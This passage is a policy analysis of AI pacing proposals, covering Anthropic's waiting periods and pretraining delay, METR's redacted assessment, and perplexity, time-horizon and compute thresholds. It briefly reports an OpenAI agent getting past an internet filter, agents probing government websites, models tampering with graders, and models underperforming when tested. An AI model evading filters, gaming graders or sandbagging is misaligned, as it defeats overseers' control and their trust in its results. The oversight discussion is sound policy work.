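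The assessment differed most from bank supervision in who controlled the findings. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it, and it shared its highest-level conclusions freely. But METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

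Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Those others include Chinese developers, so a fuller public report could shorten the American lead. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence but not to showing it to the government. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, and says members should ask to see the full report.

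McCandlish also said that METR's work began well before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it, so the redactions are not evidence that Anthropic broke that promise. The Straits Times reports that the company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices independently. Zvi calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but complains that they have "not entirely survived contact with reality". He writes that the companies let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and opening everything up is expensive and annoying.

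A law could compel a company to give more access, but it would also have to settle who employs the evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore still depends on companies inviting it in. METR is also a small organisation. The assessment took about half a year of one person's working time, spread over a small team, and needed frequent help from two Anthropic researchers whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject. Continuous supervision of every frontier developer would require far more people who understand this research, and most of them already work for those developers.

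## Anthropic's waiting period for new models

METR could give only a wide range for how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A waiting period avoids that problem because a regulator needs to know only when a company finished training a model and when it first used that model in research on the next one. Amodei's November essay listed such a rule fourth among its five principles for a federal law, and Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own.

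### The proposed law and the 14-day trial

Amodei sees AI-assisted research as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. He wanted a principled place to draw a line between them. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Under his proposal, a company with a new frontier model of "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait a fixed period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could increase that period substantially.

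The law would bind only companies at or near the frontier, and it would let them use the new model for safety work during the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Under its own rule, Anthropic will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after the model's training ends. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that work on security and alignment can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and does not promise to keep it permanently.

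Anthropic's trial applies to any model that advances the frontier, however slightly, while the proposed law applies only to a model that advances it by a large step. Under either, a company could still sell the new model, use it for work unrelated to AI research, and continue its research with older models.

### The control rod

In the essay, Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Operators insert control rods to absorb some of the neutrons and keep the reaction from growing. AI research has a similar chain, in which each model helps to build its successor.

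With a 90-day wait, every model would be at least 90 days younger than any model that helped build it. That would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and 26 for Anthropic's 14-day wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 about seven weeks apart this autumn, so its 14-day trial is unlikely to limit how often new models appear. A wait of 60 to 90 days would matter much more if automation cut model development from months to weeks.

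The comparison with a reactor is imperfect because a control rod weakens the reaction, while a waiting period only spaces out the rounds without making each one less powerful. Four rounds a year could still bring enormous change if each one made research several times faster. That is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the wait.

Human researchers are supposed to use the waiting period to study the new model, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. The Straits Times reports Amodei's view that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. But some faults take a long time to find. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a more detailed design published on the forum LessWrong in early November, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have more of these faults. They include faults that appear only when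 many agents work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps memories between tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working as a group, and two weeks may be too short to test for such behaviour.

A waiting period also doesn't oblige anyone to act on bad test results, so the company may use the model once the period ends. annawang mentions an alternative, a wait that ends when the model meets some condition. That would serve the purpose better, but a regulator would have to judge whether the model had met the condition, whereas a fixed wait requires no such judgement. Amodei leaves this judgement to other parts of the law, under which companies would assess the risks before using a model internally and regulators could forbid that use.

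### The six-week delay

The waiting period restricts how Anthropic uses a finished model. Separately, the company has postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to better protect the new model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. He said no safety or security incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

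In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now making the same move, including several of the company's most senior leaders in capabilities research. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on restricted groups of computers, and it is replacing some outside software with its own. It has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs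 that detect harmful requests.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin.

The best evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which became public on 26 October. In it, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to strengthen the protection of its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces an X user's accusation that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then rebranded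 the delay as restraint. The filing weakens that accusation, because Anthropic had given the security reason a month before the essay appeared. The filing doesn't show whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

### What a wait would cost

A company does not stop its research during a waiting period, because it can carry on with its previous model. Suppose the old model makes progress *s*₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it *s*₂ times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, the company achieves what it could have achieved with the new model in *W* × *s*₁/*s*₂ days. It therefore loses

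*W*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

days of progress at the new speed.

In the illustrative figures below, the first pair of speeds is close to recent estimates for Anthropic, and the second represents a sudden leap.

| Length of wait | Days lost if speed would rise from 1.7 to 2.0 | Days lost if speed would rise from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| 60 days | 9 | 48 |
| 90 days | 13.5 | 72 |

At the first pair of speeds, a 90-day wait shortens a seven-month lead by 13.5 days, or about 6%, and Anthropic's 14-day wait shortens it by 1%. After a sudden leap, the 90-day wait shortens it by 72 days, or about 34%, and the 14-day wait by about 5%. A wait can never shorten the lead by more than its own length, but every new model that the rule covers requires another wait. It would take about 16 waits of 90 days to use up the lead at the first pair of speeds, but only three after a leap. A waiting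 period therefore uses up little of the lead while AI help improves gradually, but much more when a single model transforms research, which is also when people would most need time to study that model.

The formula can also be used to compare the waiting period with the six-week delay of pretraining. That delay set Anthropic back by less than 42 days because some research continued. A 90-day wait would set it back by more than 42 days only if progress was at least 1.9 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. At speeds like those in the first column, Anthropic could have adopted the full 90 days by itself and lost about a third as much time as it had already accepted losing by delaying pretraining. It may have chosen 14 days because it expects much larger jumps in speed, or because it would have to wait again for every new model.

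Losses also accumulate over a series of models, because each late model delays the help it would have given to the next. The formula does not capture this effect. Gould and Bostock estimated the total delay with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress might accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The 60-day rule's total delay is only about twice the length of one wait because researchers can always fall back on a model slightly behind the newest.

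These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how far AI can accelerate research. If those assumptions are right, the choice is harder, because a 126-day delay is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing, but is almost 60% of a seven-month lead.

The formula may also overestimate how much the wait slows research. If a company would have spent 20 days testing a new model before using it anyway, a 90-day rule adds only 70 days. Researchers can also prepare experiments during the wait and run them as soon as the model is available.

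The comparison with the lead assumes that Chinese developers continue at the same pace, but ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to slow them too, because they would have weaker models to learn from. The rule could also help them. If a company released a model to the public on the first day of its wait, a Chinese lab could use the model in research 90 days before the company that built it. American companies would therefore have a reason to keep a new model private until the wait was over, and the law could require them to.

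A waiting period longer than the American lead would give Chinese researchers better AI models to work with than American researchers have. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested several ways to slow American development. One, as annawang quotes it, would allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. If China is seven months behind, American researchers would then be using models about two months behind those available to their Chinese counterparts. With a 90-day wait, the Americans' models would still be about four months ahead. American companies would have more compute in either case.

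### Drafting the rule

In mid-November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would involve and warned that policymakers would choose a flawed mechanism if nobody developed a good one first. Amodei's proposal specifies the number of days but leaves much else open. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, although the powers that the draft SAFE AI Act would give CAISI might be broad enough to impose one.

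Someone must first decide which models count as new. "Significantly greater capabilities" requires a comparison, most obviously with the company's own previous model or the best model in the industry. A company could avoid the rule by improving its model in small steps. If the law applied to any model at least 20% better than the one before, on some agreed measure, five updates of 10% each would never trigger it, although together they would make the model 61% better. annawang would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small gains add up. A minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models, and a company that wrongly declared a model exempt would pay a penalty.

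It is also unclear when a model is finished. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and they can run each one. If the wait began with the first checkpoint, a company could submit an early, weak version, keep training, and use a much stronger one as soon as training ended. If it began with the last checkpoint, every late correction would restart the wait, which would discourage companies from fixing faults.

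annawang's answer is to give each checkpoint its own wait. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, with an outside auditor. It could use that checkpoint for anything beyond safety testing only after a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the developer could not quietly substitute a better model. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights, which would otherwise be one more thing to protect from thieves.

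The same method would cover fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training a finished model a little further, often for a particular job. Each version would have its own fingerprint and waiting period, which would close a loophole but delay even small repairs. annawang therefore includes an exception for emergencies, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly trained, corrected version could counter it. The auditor could release one named checkpoint for that purpose, and the body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the decision.

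Neither scheme covers self-improvement that happens during training. annawang would let a company keep training a checkpoint during the checkpoint's waiting period. A ban on that would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused until the ban ended. But a model can write practice tasks for its own further training or grade its own attempts at them, so a company could run much of the self-improvement loop within one long training run. Anthropic's trial has the same weakness because its 14 days begin only after training.

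The exemption for safety work causes more difficulty because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, but these also determine what its next model can do. If the new model finds a task on which the grader rewards cheating, fixing the grader should make the next model more honest and probably better at the task.

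Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this. But according to Tech Trenches, the essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14-day wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. A log of these jobs, open to the embedded evaluators, would be a simple improvement. It would show them whether researchers had run the model, though they might still disagree about what the research was for.

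annawang's rule is easier to check because it forbids all internal use except safety testing. An auditor would have to establish only whether the model had run outside the tests, and not what the researchers were trying to achieve. Safety researchers would pay for this simplicity, since they would lose the help of the best model while they were trying to catch up with its capabilities.

Under every version of the rule, a company could still get more out of its old model by giving it more chips and running more copies, which would raise *s*₁ and reduce the loss. Researchers could also immediately apply whatever they had learned from training the new model. A law could prevent these things only by restricting the research itself.

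### Whether incumbents would benefit

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants a law that would protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would write the rules and then "close the club" behind them. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

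The law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which answers part of the first objection. Tech Trenches replies that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same burden as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. This is a reasonable concern about government testing and embedded evaluators, but the effect of the waiting period depends on how the law defines a new model. If the law compares each model with the best in the industry, the rule mainly burdens the leader, and a company that is catching up never has to wait. If it compares each model with the company's own previous one, everyone near the frontier waits, including newcomers. A legislator worried about incumbents could choose the first definition, but that would let several companies just behind the leader automate their research freely.

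Le Pogam's second objection applies mostly to Amodei's proposal that regulators be able to block a model, because a waiting period expires without any official's approval. The objection also applies to the agency's power to lengthen the waiting period, since "substantially" sets no maximum. Congress could set a maximum, or require its own consent for any waiting period beyond a certain length.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying in Washington. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' summary, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's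 policy staff soon promised to revise the part about state laws, and Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, still believes the company lobbies for minimal oversight, according to Diario TI. The draft is a reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, but it is not an argument against a waiting period, which others could write into law without Anthropic's help.

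Tech Trenches also doubts that Anthropic has given up much. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, has answered such criticism by saying that the company called for "pacing, not pausing". Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Tech Trenches considers that statement the best argument against his 14-day experiment, while Amodei uses it to argue for a law.

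Other companies' conduct supports Amodei on this point. The day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Anthropic's voluntary measures do not restrain Google.

### Whether the limit is too weak

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates that the trial's 14-day waits would delay disaster by only 6 × 14 = 84 days if AI escaped control after six more generations of Claude and nothing advanced during each wait. He considers both assumptions generous. Because work would continue on the old model, the formula above gives a delay of about 13 days at the first pair of speeds and 67 at the second.

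In September, Häggström compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He acknowledges that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but objects that Amodei will not adopt one without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. This follows if the danger is as great as he believes and no worse developer would take Anthropic's place. Amodei disputes both points because he believes that careful companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

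Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the proposal but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He expects that learning with confidence how to align superintelligent AI will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so no domestic rule could provide enough time, and the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

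On this view, a waiting period could help but could not solve the problem. A 60-day wait that delayed superintelligence by four months would give negotiators that much more time. It would also give regulators practice checking how companies use their models, which they would need for a stricter agreement. The danger is that Congress would pass a weak rule, regard the matter as settled and do nothing more.

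Protesters who gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, had a simpler demand, that the government ban recursive self-improvement or that the companies give it up voluntarily. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, argues that Anthropic's leaders are far too confident that they can manage recursive self-improvement safely, and that their political work steers towards regulation too mild to make the world safe enough. A ban would avoid any dispute over whether 14 or 90 days is enough, but regulators would still have to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would cover the chip software and data filters that companies have used for years, and a narrower ban would have to define what remained legal.

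Zvi worries less than Amodei about the downsides of a stricter limit. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country took part. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause mainly because of China, or would not support one even under a perfectly verified agreement.

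## Limits set by how capable a model is

A waiting period delays a new model by the same number of days however dangerous it turns out to be. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed limits that depend on what a model can do.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic idea. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. In the article's main example, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' voluntary policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. The November proposals would replace each company's own thresholds with common ones.

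### A ceiling and a series of thresholds

Altman and Brockman want two limits. The first is a ceiling on how much smarter than people AI may become. It would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because OpenAI thinks people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The ceiling could rise as people become more capable and more confident in safety techniques. The second limit is a series of thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the near term, and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

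The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI has found that its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. Developers now rely heavily on programs that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to these programs.

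Amodei's fifth principle puts the government in charge of slowing frontier AI development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he describes two ways the law could do this. It could cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain thresholds without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

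One reason to base limits on capability rather than compute is that better methods get more out of the same chips. Anthropic's June framework for regulation used compute, among other criteria, to decide which developers the rules should cover, starting at models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company already planned to move to capability-based criteria because it expected the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

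OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce its limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. It may still support a role for governments. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that earlier in 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. But an agreement among companies lasts only as long as they are willing to keep it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both already written rules that they can relax when a competitor doesn't hold back.

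### Perplexity

A legal threshold needs a number that an outsider can check. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Amodei has welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ the same for the second, and so on up to *N* tokens. Then

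perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

If each word in "Cats chase mice" is one token, and a model gives "Cats" a probability of 1/8, "chase" 1/4 and "mice" 1/2, the product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that was certain of every correct word would reach the minimum of 1. A lower perplexity means better prediction because it falls only when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come.

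OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which is also the average error that pretraining reduces:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

For the two imperfect models in the example, it is 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki's main figures look like this when converted back, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
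|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki values the measure partly because progress in pretraining should stay informative as models improve. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4 because models had mastered them. The score also doesn't depend on whether people or AI made an improvement, so a perplexity limit could restrain recursive self-improvement without anyone having to work out which model did which research. Pachocki thinks AI could suddenly produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would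 keep up.

Choosing the value is hard. In Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Zvi adds that mathematics and perplexity may have improved together simply because everything about the models was improving. *There is no IQ for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally to the belief that AI will reach predictable thresholds of intelligence. A limit could still make sense, since not knowing which abilities will appear next is a good reason to stop and check. But 0.70 would be a judgement about how far to go without that knowledge, not a calculation of danger. Pachocki has set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

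Perplexity also doesn't help in judging whether a model has reached OpenAI's ceiling, which is defined relative to people. It compares one model with another, and OpenAI gives no human score for comparison.

### What the score misses

Perplexity doesn't measure any of the gains made after pretraining. A model that reasons at length before answering can do far more than one that answers at once, but Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity. Zvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, scores 150. A law setting a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity would have reflected more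 of the recent advances.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, but one company's software divides it into 10% fewer tokens. That model's total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.84 (0.76 / 0.9) instead of 0.76. This difference is larger than the gap between OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs and the range in which Pachocki expects the next surprises. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which removes this distortion.

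The results also depend on the text used for testing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's results because it tests its models on its own internal code. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki himself warns that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A company could exploit this to stay under a limit by leaving much of the code out of pretraining and adding it afterwards. An agency could make that harder by testing on varied text that it kept secret.

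Pachocki's last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If that floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the removable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equally spaced thresholds could become more dangerous to cross as scores fall.

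### Time horizons and capability indices

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, does reflect reasoning, because METR tests the finished model. It is also easier for a legislator to understand than perplexity. A law could, for example, forbid a company to train models that can do tasks that take a person a month until the company had better ways of monitoring them.

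METR's tests could not currently be used to enforce that limit. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon has doubled every four months since METR tested that model in March, December's best models can handle tasks nearly five times as long. Harder tests would help, but someone has to write tasks that take a person weeks and then pay people to do them.

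The result also depends on how METR treats cheating. A model might attempt 20 tasks of the same length, solve eight honestly, fail eight, and pass four by tampering with the grader. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. These rates would put the model's horizon above, below, and exactly at that length, respectively. There are reasonable arguments for each choice. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but the skill it used to cheat may be more dangerous than the skill the task tests.

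Lifland and colleagues suggested measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding private tests to make it harder to game and having outside evaluators run it on unreleased models. Saturation is less of a problem for an index because Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, when the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Epoch's one-point margin of error is less than a month's progress, which is precise enough for a rule meant to cause delays of several months. But a score of, say, 175 does not correspond to any particular danger. New tests can also favour some models over others, so the law would have to specify a version of the index.

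Researchers designed all these tests for developers who want high scores. If the law set a threshold, a company would want its best model to score just below it. The model might also underperform if it recognised that it was being tested, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests. Perplexity is probably the hardest measure for a model to fake, because evaluators can measure it before reinforcement learning has trained the model to pursue tasks. A sensible rule might set limits on both perplexity and an index, and apply whichever a model reached first.

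Anthropic would rather use evaluations of particular capabilities, but Zvi complains that it has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. He wants the company to publish its perplexity scores, though he concedes that securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI has already paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use in which they could operate tools. On 20 September an agent in one training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run before pausing the others. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

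An incident triggered this pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it. Under the thresholds that OpenAI now proposes, a test score would trigger a pause, and OpenAI would not decide for itself when to end it.

OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The claim is plausible, because its American rivals are within a few months of it and were free to continue. But OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage, since it uses the episode to argue for shared standards. Its perplexity graph continues through GPT-6.2 to a still better internal model, which suggests any setback was temporary, though OpenAI may have pretrained those models before September.

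### What a threshold does to the lead

A capability threshold stops the leader first. Those behind the leader can keep going until they reach the threshold, and a Chinese company outside American law can then go past it. Followers can also reach the threshold faster by copying American models. Beyond it, they would have no stronger American model to copy, which should slow them down.

The cost to the lead depends on when the safeguards are ready. Suppose an American company is ten months from a threshold, a Chinese one is seven months behind it, and the safeguards will take twelve months. The American company waits for two months and then passes the threshold five months before its Chinese rival gets there. In general, if the safeguards are ready *S* months from now and the follower will reach the threshold in *F* months, a leader that has had to wait keeps a lead of

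*F* − *S*

months. How early the leader reached the threshold makes no difference. If AI help doubled the American company's pace, it would arrive after five months, wait for seven, and still have a lead of five months. It could do better only by finishing the safeguards sooner, so a firm threshold gives the leader a strong reason to move people and compute from capabilities to safety.

The danger is that the follower speeds up too. If both companies progressed twice as fast and the safeguards still took twelve months, the Chinese company would reach the threshold after eight and a half months and pass it three and a half months before the American one could. AI would presumably speed up work on the safeguards as well, but Pachocki doubts the speedup would be large enough.

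This calculation leaves out the progress a company can make while it is stopped. The company can buy chips, improve its methods on smaller models and prepare its next training run, so it may make up some of the lost time once the agency lets it continue. That protects the lead but weakens the limit, because the first model past the threshold could be far more capable than anyone had planned for. Several closely spaced thresholds would make such a jump smaller but would require more stops.

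If the agency blocked only public release, the visible lead would shrink while self-improvement continued inside the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei's principle would let the authorities block training as well.

Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a good measure should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. Within the United States, a common capability threshold could meet that test, since the company with the best safeguards would be the first allowed to pass it. Between countries, the threshold would fail the test unless China accepted a similar limit or the safeguards were ready before Chinese developers reached the threshold.

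## Limits on research inputs and delays in release

Waiting periods and capability thresholds apply to particular models. A government could instead restrict research inputs, above all compute, or make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk examines how Chinese developers would fare under each policy.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research inputs would erase a sizeable part of the US lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the lead in finished models and might even widen it. If so, the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. ChinaTalk bases this on how much Chinese labs depend on American ones, which it argues is missing from the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed and eventually take the lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, put the lead at six to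 nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. Amodei wrote in September, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

### Caps on compute and on automated research

ChinaTalk starts from proposals by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought. The AI Futures Project's proposal is a set of options that Lifland and colleagues worked out in about a week in August and call tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. One or more of these rules would then replace it:

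| Rule | Suggested figure | What outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for safety research | 70% and 25% | Where the compute goes, and whether the company publishes its safety work |
| Minimum age of any model used in AI research | Nine months | Whether a newer model has done or assisted such research |
| Maximum risk of an existential catastrophe | About 1% a month for each company | The company's plans and safeguards, from which assessors estimate the risk |

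The federal government would enforce all three, with help from auditors with extensive access inside the companies. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify the compute shares.

The first rule would leave companies 5% of their compute for making models more capable. To stop companies from getting around this limit, Lifland and colleagues would ban them from training on records of customers' work or on data that a customer generates and sells back to them. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, so companies would also have to publish the code and results from the safety share of their compute, with some exceptions. Any capabilities research done there would then help competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Those competitors include Chinese labs, which could use the published results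 for free. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only once it was producing safety research without much progress in capabilities.

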